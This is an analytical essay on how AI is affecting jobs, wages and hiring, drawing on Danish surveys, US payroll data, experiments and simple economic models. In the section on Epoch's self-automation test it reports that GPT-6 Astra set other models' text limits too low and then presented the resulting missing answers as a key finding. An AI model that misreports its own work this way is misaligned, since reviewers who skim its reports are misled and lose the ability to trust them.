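For sales, the figures are weaker. *AI still barely features in most sales job ads, new data shows* (Gupta, 2026) reports that job postings in sales and marketing rose by nearly 20% in July. One month is too short to establish a trend. The article was written for an Australian business site, and Australia's financial year begins in July, when many companies get new budgets. Most sales ads also don't mention AI, so there is little reason to credit AI with the increase. *Indeed chief economist says the sectors most exposed to AI are seeing a surge in demand* (Burleigh, 2026) notes that Microsoft counts sales representatives among the workers whom generative AI affects most. A rise in postings could therefore be a good sign for the optimists if it continued for a year or two.

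### Customer support

Ju and Aral cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which an AI assistant made customer support workers 15% more productive on average. A support centre with 100 employees could then handle the same number of requests with 87. To keep all 100 busy, it would need 15% more requests.

Some latent demand for customer support probably exists, because customers give up when they wait too long. But people contact support mainly when something has gone wrong, so demand should level off quickly once waits are short. Companies also have good reason to fix the faults that lead customers to call.

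The Danish finding of no change in hours or earnings also held for customer support. By the end of 2024, AI had apparently neither created nor removed much support work in Denmark. The assistant in Brynjolfsson's research helped a person answer each customer, so the 15% figure can't be used to predict the effect of AI agents that handle whole requests on their own.

### Which of the four has risen?

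The type of evidence varies by function. In the table, "no change" refers to Danish chatbot users up to December 2024, and a rise in job openings does not necessarily mean a rise in employment.

| Work | Output | Human hours | Jobs | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Up per person in the ad experiment | No change | US vacancies up in 2026, hiring at large technology companies down | No change |
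| Product development | Better proposals, number not tested | Unknown | Openings for product managers up, hires flat or down | Unknown |
| Design | Unknown | Unknown | Down at technology companies | Unknown |
| Recruiting | Unknown | Unknown | Openings up strongly from a low point | Unknown |
| Sales | Unknown | Unknown | Postings up in July 2026, too short a period to judge | Unknown |
| Customer support | Up about 15% per person with an assistant | No change | Unknown | No change |
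| Ebooks | About three times as many | Unknown | Many new authors, established ones still active | Unknown |
| Stock images | Up 136% | Unknown | More active artists, fewer of them without AI | Probably up per artist |

Stock images come closest to what Levie predicts, since output, sales and the number of artists all increased. But an "active artist" may be someone who uploads a few pictures in the evening, so 47% more artists could mean far less than 47% more employment. The marketplace also pays artists per sale rather than for their time, so newcomers can join easily but bear the risk that nobody buys their work. A company that hires a marketer takes on that risk itself, and may wait for sales to rise before hiring another.

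## How do tool access, training and experience decide who benefits?

On the stock image marketplace, AI brought in many new artists while the number working without it fell. A similar split could occur inside companies. Output and jobs could both grow while many workers lose out because they have no access to good AI tools, don't know how to use them well or lack the experience employers want. So far, the clearest divide in employment is by age. American payroll records show falling employment among people in their early twenties in AI-exposed occupations, but no comparable fall among older colleagues.

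### Who uses AI at work?

*The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about a year after ChatGPT came out. Overall, 41% had used ChatGPT for work, ranging from 65% of marketing professionals to 12% of financial advisers. Users were younger and less experienced than their colleagues, yet they had earned slightly more even before ChatGPT existed. Among workers with the same occupation, age, experience, wealth and sex, those who earned twice as much were about six percentage points more likely to have used it.

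Doubts about the tool explain little of this. Workers thought ChatGPT could halve the time they needed for about a third of their tasks, but even among those who expected such a saving on a task, only about 23% planned to use it within two weeks. Of the rest, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted its use. Fewer than 9% feared becoming redundant or dependent on it. Humlum and Vestergaard showed a random group of workers experts' estimates of the time they could save. These workers became more optimistic but used ChatGPT no more than the others did over the next two weeks.

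Barriers were much more common outside engineering. Among people who expected large savings, 82% of financial advisers faced a barrier, compared with 35% of software developers. Any expansion of work in finance or law may therefore come later than in software, even if demand is just as elastic.

The survey also included a question about what workers would do if ChatGPT saved them time on a task. About 37% said they would do no more of it. Only 24% said they would give it a larger share of their working time, which Koren and colleagues call the Jevons paradox for knowledge work. The rest said they would do more of the task without giving it a larger share of their time. These were predictions by people who mostly don't set their own workloads. Among teachers, whose timetables are fairly fixed, 61% expected to do no more.

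*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses more recent American data, from Gallup's surveys of more than 30,000 employees. The share who used AI several times a week or more rose from under 10% in 2023 to over 27% in early 2026.

| Group of American employees | Share using AI frequently |
|---|---|
| Earning $180,000 or more | nearly 46% |
| Earning under $48,000 | about 19% |
| Senior leaders | low 40s |
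| Staff without management duties | low 20s |
| Technology and mathematics | about 60% |
| Hospitality, travel and food | 15% |

Some of these differences reflect the kind of work people do, since a cook has less use for a chatbot than a programmer does. But the gap in AI use between high and low earners has been widening. Since 2024, frequent use has grown mainly because occasional users began to use AI more, while few non-users took it up.

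### Managers as gatekeepers

Employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently. The strategy may not have caused this difference, because people who already use AI every day probably hear more about their employer's plans for it. Only 26% of workers strongly agreed that their employer had communicated a clear strategy. Makridis also found that frequent use was linked to more burnout where there was no clear strategy, and that this link was weaker where there was one.

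Middle managers can slow adoption even when executives want it. For *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (2026), Merritt, Dominski and colleagues randomly assigned about 2,000 American and British managers in November 2025 to watch one of three short videos. One presented evidence that AI raises productivity, another presented evidence that it displaces workers, and the third presented neutral facts about AI companies.

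The video on productivity had no significant effect on average, perhaps because over 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI. The video on job losses made managers much less willing to adopt AI or argue for it, and about two-thirds of those who watched it scored below the neutral group's average. It also lowered their staffing plans, with about 58% below the neutral group's average for staffing.

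The managers cut back their plans for both AI and staff, and those who had been planning to hire reacted most strongly. This is surprising because managers who believed that AI could replace workers might have planned for more AI and fewer people, while those who wanted to protect their staff might have planned for less AI and the same number of people. Merritt and colleagues interpret the result as a preference for keeping things as they are. They measured intentions right after a two-minute video, so the effect on real decisions could be much smaller. But if it lasts, alarming news about AI could reduce hiring in teams where AI has not replaced anyone.

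### Who pays for the computing?

Most companies have bought AI in its cheapest form. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that adoption was widespread but, at most firms, shallow and focused on subscriptions. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026) found that over half of small and medium-sized British firms used AI in early 2026, up from about a third in 2025, but only about one in ten had a system tailored to its own operations.

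A subscription usually has a known price per person, but agents that work for hours can use far more computing, and their cost depends on how much they do. Levie has pointed out that marketing, sales and legal teams have never had computing budgets. Engineering teams have rented computers for years and are used to bills that vary.

Suppose a legal team costs $2 million a year, almost all of it for ten lawyers. If AI grows from 1% to 10% of the team's spending, as Levie expects, its annual AI bill would rise from $20,000 to $200,000, roughly the cost of one lawyer. Without extra money from the company, the team would have to give up a lawyer or do without the agents.

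Such bills are also hard to forecast. The average request from a coding agent nearly tripled in length between March and October 2026. If the price per token and the number of requests stayed the same, a budget that would last a year at the March length would last just over four months at the October length. A team that has never managed this kind of bill might respond by strictly limiting use.

Still, a department can lack a computing budget without lacking money. Marketing departments spend heavily on advertising, and legal departments pay outside law firms. If AI lets them keep more work in-house, as it has at Dropbox, the savings can pay for the computing. A sales team that spends most of its budget on salaries and commission has less money to shift. The missing budgets therefore seem more likely to delay Levie's expansion than to prevent it, and departments that can move money will probably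 benefit first.

Company size may also affect who benefits. Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected AI to cause a small net fall in employment in the near term. Larger companies were more likely to expect cuts in routine clerical jobs, and smaller ones to expect more technical jobs. This fits Levie's argument that small firms will take on projects they could never staff before, but it also means that the new technical jobs will usually be at different companies, and go to different people, from the clerical jobs that are lost.

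### Does training help?

Even short training can make a difference. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave 164 law students an exam on spotting the legal issues in a case. One group had no AI, another could use a language model if they wished, and a third had the same choice after about ten minutes of training. Access without training did not improve results. Training raised the share of students who used the model from 26% to 41%, and the trained group scored 0.27 grade points (about a third of a letter grade) higher than the untrained group with access.

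Chen and Bao think the training worked mainly by getting more students to use the model, though their estimates are imprecise. The training probably also helped students who would have used the model anyway, unless chance made the difference between the groups look larger than it was. If only the additional 15% of students who used the model had benefited, each would have had to gain 1.8 grade points, or nearly two full letter grades, which is unlikely.

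Lawyers seem to have a similar problem. Factor, a company that trains lawyers to use AI, surveyed 200 legal professionals. Bloomberg Government's *We Trained 3,000 Lawyers in Generative AI. Here’s What We Learned* (2026) reports that more than 80% of legal teams said they had broad access to AI tools, but less than a third said they were very confident using them. Factor has an interest in finding a need for training, but the result agrees with what Danish workers said.

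Knowing how to use a tool may not be enough to benefit from it. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all of them received access to leading models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A random group also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice.

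The start-ups that studied these cases found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in strategy and product development. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and had 1.9 times as much revenue. The top tenth had the largest revenue gains, so a typical start-up probably gained much less than the average suggests. As a group, the start-ups also sought 39.5% less outside investment. These results strongly support the expectation that AI will increase output, but the extra output did not change these companies' demand for labour.

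AI can even harm people who don't know which of its suggestions to follow. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya in 2023. Half could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help through WhatsApp, and the other half received a business guide. Both groups had a brief introduction, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, and 80% of the owners had never used generative AI.

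On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained over 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but the struggling owners were especially likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and spending more on advertising. The more successful owners found ideas that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

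The Kenyan experiment compared AI with a guide, so it can't show whether more training would have protected the weaker owners. They seem to have needed business judgement more than practice with a chatbot. For a well-defined task, skill with AI can matter more than earlier achievement. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with AI or with ordinary materials. The ability to get useful answers from AI and check them predicted who gained from it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Giving people a map of the subject's main concepts made results less unequal.

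It is less clear whether experience with AI improves people's results. Frequent use has grown, but it could grow without anyone achieving more. Among the early Claude Code users studied by Demirer and colleagues, commits jumped when a better model came out, whereas practice should have produced a more gradual rise. But commits only measure quantity, and experienced users may have become better at choosing what to build or spotting mistakes.

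### Young workers in AI-exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on experience comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers ranked occupations by how much language models could affect their tasks and divided them into fifths.

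They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three.

If exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have employed 110 young workers for every 100 they employed in November 2022. Instead they employed 89, or 19% fewer than 110. About half of this shortfall is lost jobs, and the other half is growth that these occupations missed. The shortfall has widened from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%.

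The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and the rate fell at least as much in the most exposed ones. This agrees with the research on slower hiring that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, and it explains how graduates can struggle to find a first job when few companies announce layoffs.

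Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used Anthropic's data on Claude conversations to separate occupations where people mainly have AI do tasks for them from those where it mainly helps them do the work. Young workers' employment fell where automation was common. An increase of one standard deviation in automating use was associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth at ages 22 to 25, and the effect shrank with age. Where people used AI more to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, but the gain was statistically significant only for workers over 40, at about two points.

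The theory of labour demand would predict this if AI can easily replace beginners in some occupations. The condition e > σ may then fail for beginners while holding for their managers in the same market. One reason could be that beginners rely mostly on what textbooks and courses teach, which language models have also learned, while experienced staff also know things they picked up by dealing with customers, colleagues and past failures. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that depend more on knowledge gained on the job, though the comparison doesn't prove that AI was the cause.

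Pay has changed much less than employment. Base salaries changed similarly in occupations more and less exposed to AI, for both young and older workers. The data exclude bonuses and company shares, which are largest in some of the most exposed jobs, so part of any change in pay could be missing from them.

### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused. They tested several alternative explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some respect other than AI exposure. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, using firms with records since 2018.

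| Adjustment | Difference in growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 |
| All three | −8, not statistically significant |

Interest rates, a popular explanation for the slump in technology jobs, make almost no difference to the gap. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out computer occupations or technology firms, so the slump in software hiring isn't enough to explain it.

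Education is a much more serious problem, because adjusting for it halves the estimate. If something else has hurt recent graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better. But AI may be particularly good at the work people study for at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. It isn't possible to tell which is right from these data, because graduates make up at most 35% of workers in each of the least exposed occupations.

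The timing is also ambiguous. Compared with other young workers, those in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of the decline reversed that gain, and the remaining 17 came after November 2022. Earlier in 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that, after accounting for changes in each firm's overall employment, the decline became significant only in 2024. They concluded that causes other than AI were at least partly responsible for the earlier losses. Such estimates have since proved sensitive to how researchers prepare the data.

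National figures show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed young workers fell behind the least exposed by about 13 points in the ADP data but by only 2 points in the Census Bureau's large household survey, which is too small a gap to distinguish from zero. The two sources show similar gaps, both over 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration. Changes to the Census Bureau's population estimates explain some of the difference.

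So the 19% figure is a poor estimate for the whole American economy, but the decline in office-based industries looks real. The ADP sample also has few very small firms. If recent graduates are founding or joining start-ups, as Slok predicts, many of those jobs would be missing from the data.

### Senior and entry-level vacancies

Job postings show the same shift towards experience. Indeed Hiring Lab classified American postings by responsibilities and training, and compared May 2026 with January 2025.

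| Level | Change in postings | Share of all postings, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | +13.5% | about 14% |
| Mid-level | −6.7% | about 40% |
| Entry-level | −6.3% | about 46% |

Senior jobs are a small part of the market, so their growth offsets little of the decline elsewhere. These figures imply that the number of mid-level and entry-level postings fell by between three and four for every senior posting employers added.

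Software development has the highest share of senior postings of any sector, at 69.3% in the first quarter of 2026, while only 4.5% were for beginners. Senior jobs also made up most of the recent recovery in developer postings. Between 2019 and 2025, the senior share in technology grew by nine percentage points, mostly at the expense of mid-level jobs, whose share fell by 7.7 points. The entry-level share fell by just over one point, partly because it was already small. Developers with a few years' experience may therefore have more reason to worry than a debate focused on graduates suggests.

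The cause is uncertain here too. In healthcare, which is less exposed to AI, the entry-level share of postings fell by 5.2 points over the same period, much more than in technology. Indeed Hiring Lab cites New York Fed research that links recent graduates' troubles more closely to remote work, which could make beginners harder to train.

### Why help for beginners may not get them hired

Earlier experiments suggested the opposite, because the least skilled people often gained most from AI. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave law students realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. AI made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly. Where quality did improve, the weakest students gained most. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that AI also narrowed, but did not close,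 the gap between people with more and less education in a study of 1,174 adults who worked on a business problem.

These experiments measure how well a given group of people does a task, but an employer can choose who does it. In a hypothetical example, a law firm needs a memo. A junior lawyer costs $40 an hour and a senior lawyer costs $100, and a senior has to spend an hour checking anything a junior writes.

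| | Junior writes, senior checks | Senior writes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 8 hours + 1 hour = $420 | 5 hours = $500 |
| With AI | 3 hours + 1 hour = $220 | 2 hours = $200 |

AI saves the junior five hours and the senior three. The junior's percentage saving is also larger, so an experiment would correctly find that AI helps beginners most. But the firm used to save $80 by giving the memo to the junior, and now it saves $20 by giving it to the senior. Checking the junior's work still takes an hour, which now makes up almost half the cost of using a junior.

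The senior's time on each memo rises from one hour to two, so the firm needs more senior hours even if it writes the same number of memos. If demand grows and senior lawyers become scarce, juniors will be worth hiring again, because a memo takes half as much senior time when a junior works on it. Elastic demand could therefore help beginners, but only after experienced people are fully occupied.

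Another reason to hire juniors, which the example leaves out, is that some of them become seniors. No firm can count on this benefit, since the people it trains may leave for a competitor. If every firm cuts back on hiring juniors, experienced staff will be harder to find in a few years. AI could make up for some of the lost training, depending on how people use it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates wrote an essay on an unfamiliar topic with or without AI and then took a test without it. Students who had used AI did better straight away and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The advantage lasted for those who had used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had let it write for them.

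The experiment with adults points the same way. People who relied heavily on AI did well on the business problem even with little effort, but they did much better on later work without AI only if they had also worked hard themselves. An employer who sees only the finished work can't easily tell who worked hard, so good work could be weaker evidence that a beginner is worth hiring.

### Gender and country

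In the Danish survey, women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. The gap was still 12 points between colleagues in the same workplace with similar tasks. Women expected about the same time savings as men. Among those who saw a large saving but did not plan to use ChatGPT, 45% of women said they needed training, while men more often mentioned employers' restrictions or confidential data. Better training might narrow the gap. But the survey is almost three years old, and use has spread a great deal since.

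Women also face more of the risk. In the American payroll data, they work in more exposed occupations than men at every age, and employment has fallen more steeply for young women than for young men. Brynjolfsson and colleagues link this steeper fall to the larger number of women in exposed jobs that are declining. Within the most exposed fifth of occupations, men are more likely than women to have technical jobs such as software development.

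Countries are harder to compare because researchers have asked different questions in each. Humlum and Vestergaard later found no effect on hours or earnings in Denmark, but they compared chatbot users with non-users, which would miss a fall in hiring that hurt beginners in both groups. Their finding is therefore compatible with the American payroll data. In Kenya, the participants ran their own businesses, so bad advice from AI directly reduced their income.

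Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell most, by about 19%, in the US states with the highest Claude use relative to the size of their workforce, and least in those with the lowest. This is what one would expect if AI were responsible, but states that adopt AI early probably also have more technology companies, whose hiring slowed for other reasons. Researchers also can't tell from ADP's anonymous records which firms had adopted AI.

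## Would more work still mean more jobs if AI could do almost all of it?

Growing demand could lead companies to hire beginners again once experienced staff are fully occupied, but only if the extra work still needs people. Most studies of AI at work cover tools that left a large part of every task to a human. If AI could do nearly all of it, companies could meet even a huge rise in demand by buying more computing power instead of hiring.

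### More computing instead of more hours

The optimistic essay by arachnemag quotes the writer David Oks, who expects growing demand to absorb many efficiency gains as long as people still have something to add to production. One reader replied that this holds only if there is a limit to how far AI can replace human intelligence. Without one, people could keep finding new uses for intelligence, but AI could supply all of it.

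Jevons's example of the steam plough shows how work could increase without creating more jobs. A cheaper steam plough would have meant more ploughing and more coal use, but less work for horses.

At some companies, computing use is already growing faster than human working hours could. According to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the top 10% of OpenAI researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer of 2026.

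A milder version of the objection is that human work will grow, but different people will do it. *Jevons Inversion*, an essay from the start of 2026, predicts millions of new "vibe engineers" who direct agents but cannot write code, and fewer application developers who build similar products at one company after another. Its example is a single-use program to reformat data. Describing the program to an agent and running it took seven minutes, while doing the job by hand would have taken two hours. At that rate, the person would need about 17 such jobs to fill the same two hours.

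### Sixteen times as many tasks

Total human hours equal the number of tasks multiplied by the human hours each one needs. Suppose a task used to take a person eight hours, and AI now does all of it except half an hour of human review. The number of tasks would have to grow 16-fold to keep total human hours constant.

| Human time left per task | Growth in tasks that keeps human hours constant |
|---|---|
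| 4 hours | 2-fold |
| 48 minutes | 10-fold |
| 30 minutes | 16-fold |
| 6 minutes | 80-fold |
| None | No growth is enough |

The price may not fall 16-fold, because computing costs money too. At $100 an hour, the task used to cost $800. If the review costs $50 and the computing another $50, the task now costs $100, an eighth of the old price. Customers would have to buy 16 times as many tasks to keep people working the same number of hours. That would double customers' total spending, and half of the money would go to computing.

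The calculation also assumes that AI always succeeds. If it sometimes fails and a person then has to do the whole task, more human work remains.

| Share of tasks AI gets right | Average human hours per task | Growth in tasks that keeps human hours constant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 | 1.8-fold |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.8-fold |
| 95% | 0.9 | 8.9-fold |
| 100% | 0.5 | 16-fold |

Going from 95% to 100% nearly doubles how much the number of tasks must grow for people to keep their hours. An agent that works well but not perfectly may therefore do little harm to employment, while a small further improvement could do a lot of harm.

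An ordinary model upgrade can substantially cut the human time a task takes. In METR's pilot experiment, a single change of model produced a 1.8-fold speed-up, counting only active human time, so the number of such tasks would have to grow 1.8-fold to keep total human working time the same.

All of these figures take customers' incomes as given. That is reasonable for one industry, but AI may reduce the need for labour in many industries at once, and most customers are also workers. If their pay falls, they will buy less unless prices fall faster. The owners of computing would have more to spend, though not necessarily on things that people make. Bessen's model covers one market at a time, so it can't show the combined effect of these changes.

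### Why deciding and delivering might stay human

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will not get close to doing the whole job. In June 2026, they divided software work into three layers: deciding what to build, executing it and delivering the result. AI has compressed execution, but they argue that better models alone will not remove the need for people in the other two layers.

Their first piece of evidence is that coding never took up most of developers' time. A 2019 paper they cite reviewed earlier studies and found that developers spent 9% to 61% of their time coding. If coding time fell to zero and everything else took as long as before, a project would need 9% to 61% fewer hours. Output would then have to grow by 10% to 156% to keep total hours constant, far less than 16-fold.

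The other layers might even grow. Fortune (2026) describes a slide by Narayanan that compares work to a hamburger in which AI has shrunk the patty to a sliver, while the buns, "decide" and "deliver", have become thicker. If projects need more deciding and checking than they used to, output can grow even less and still keep the number of jobs from falling.

Narayanan and Kapoor think deciding is hard to automate because it involves users' needs, the market, a company's priorities and sometimes regulation. They accept that AI will take over more decisions. But they argue that once every company can delegate a decision to AI, doing so gives none of them an advantage, so people move on to harder questions. Since software keeps getting more complex, they see no end to this process.

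This better explains why human judgement could stay valuable than why many people would be needed to exercise it. A company may need only one good product strategy whether it has ten programs or a thousand. If AI takes over a hundred routine decisions and a manager spends the saved time on one important one, the manager's job is safe, but the people who made the routine decisions may not be needed. AI companies are already delegating some of this work to AI. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

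The argument about delivery rests on accountability. Someone has to answer for software that loses customers' money or exposes their data, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider today's AI too unreliable to work unsupervised. They cite SWE-chat, a collection of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents, in which only 44% of the agents' code ended up in the developers' commits. Code written with little human supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code that people wrote alone. The developers volunteered to share their sessions, so they may not be typical.

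Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if AI became reliable, society could keep people accountable through norms, liability law and regulation. That is possible, but people can be accountable for work without spending long on it. GitHub rewrote its Copilot software without anyone reading all of the new code. A law that requires a human signature preserves far fewer hours of human work than one that requires a human to read everything, and companies would have good reason to lobby for the signature requirement.

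Both layers depend on understanding the code and the business, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a separate bottleneck. In SWE-chat, developers asked agents to explain existing code more often than they asked for new code. This supports the claim that understanding takes a lot of effort, but it also means agents are helping with it.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. The comparison is awkward for an argument about jobs, since one crane replaces many labourers. They still expect more engineering jobs because they think demand for software is highly elastic and nowhere near its limit, citing the roughly hundred million lines of code in a modern car. They also doubt the prediction in *Jevons Inversion* that amateurs will take over much of the work, because people had similar hopes for the programming languages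 FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL and were wrong. But a person still had to write the instructions in those languages, and agents can write them instead.

### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

The research group Epoch AI tested how well AI can do whole pieces of office work by giving models tasks that its own staff do. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

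The two best models in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch would have rejected or revised all these results if an employee had submitted them, so the score does not mean AI could do 65% of the work.

The failures were often due to poor judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who knew the subject would probably notice this, but someone skimming a well-written report might miss it. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They could also suggest promising research directions, but struggled to turn them into practical experiments.

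In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of deciding, at least for now. But the lack of any passes is less reassuring than it sounds, because Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce acceptable charts on most first attempts. Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks once AI can do them, the remaining ones will always look hard. Epoch is also a small organisation that does unusually demanding research.

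A larger test covers freelance projects such as architecture, video editing and web apps. Evaluators compare AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test came out. Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, still a small share of the projects but about six times the earlier rate.

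### How long can agents work alone?

METR's best-known measure is the "time horizon". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as how long people need for software tasks that an AI completes half the time. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person eight hours, which is the first row of the reliability table above. This doesn't mean that the agent can run unattended for a working day.

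The horizon of the best models has recently doubled about every four months, by METR's measurements. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. So the doubling rate alone is a poor basis for predicting when AI will be able to do a month's work.

On 20 November, METR updated the measure with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential on some abilities but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than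 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Agents can run for a long time if they can reliably check their work. Patel notes that AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and agents kept fixing errors in Bun's code while Sumner's team slept. An advertising campaign has no equivalent test, and its results may take months.

The newest models are still better at checkable tasks than at judgement. METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at checkable tasks, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research. Jobs that consist mostly of checkable work therefore look much closer to the bottom row of the reliability table than jobs that depend on judgement do.

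### What would happen to wages?

Economists have modelled both a future in which some tasks still need people and one in which none do. Charles Jones of Stanford has built models with "weak links", in which the tasks that improve most slowly hold back the whole economy. *We Won't Be Missed*, a 2025 paper by Pascual Restrepo of Yale, examines what happens when computing can do every task that growth depends on.

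A small example shows why the two cases differ so much. Suppose an economy needs judgement J and execution E, and that output is

Y = 2JE/(J + E).

This formula has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so plentiful execution can't make up for a shortage of judgement. A hundred people supply the judgement and computers supply the execution. In the second case, a unit of computing can also do one person's share of the judgement. Each worker earns what one more worker would add to output.

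| Units of computing | Output if judgement needs people | Wage (index) | Workers' share of income | Output if AI can judge too | Wage (index) | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 182 | 331 | 91% | 550 | 100 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 198 | 392 | 99% | 5,050 | 100 | 1% |

When judgement requires people, a hundredfold increase in computing almost doubles output but almost quadruples wages, because workers become the bottleneck and receive nearly all the income. When AI can also make the judgements, output grows fiftyfold but wages stay the same, because an employer won't pay a person more than it would cost to have computers do the same work.

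Restrepo reaches the same conclusion in a much more general model. In it, wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. People may still do some work that growth doesn't depend on.

Wages can also fall. If AI in the example became ten times as efficient at judgement but no better at execution, a worker who could only do judgement would compete with a much cheaper substitute. With plenty of computing available, the wage index would drop from 100 to about 23.

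The first case is the best outcome optimists could hope for, and it should raise developers' pay. American developers' median salary rose more slowly than consumer prices between 2022 and 2025, so employers were not yet bidding up pay as they would if developers were the scarce input. But most of that period came before the best agents, and senior reviewers' pay could have risen faster than the median.

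### Work for everyone, at what pay?

A common reply to fears of full automation is comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, it can't do everything at once as long as computing is scarce, so it makes sense to use AI where its lead is greatest and leave other work to people.

Suppose an hour on a large computer can produce either $200 worth of drug research or 20 replies to customers. A person can't do the research but can write four replies an hour. Each reply the computer writes costs the company $10 in lost research, so the company would pay a person up to $10 per reply, or $40 an hour, even though the computer writes replies five times as fast.

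Now suppose computing becomes so plentiful that the best remaining use of another hour of it is worth only $10. Each reply by computer then costs 50 cents, so the person can earn at most $2 an hour. The person still has a comparative advantage in writing replies, but few people could live on that wage unless prices fell a lot, and offering it would be illegal in many countries.

Computing is scarce enough today that the first situation is realistic for some work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. Those tasks won't necessarily go to people, though, because a cheaper model may be good enough.

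### How long could an expansion last?

Forecasters disagree mainly about whether AI can speed up its own development enough to overcome its current weaknesses. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. But on 13 November he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is already good at, because researchers can try many ideas and measure which ones make a model better.

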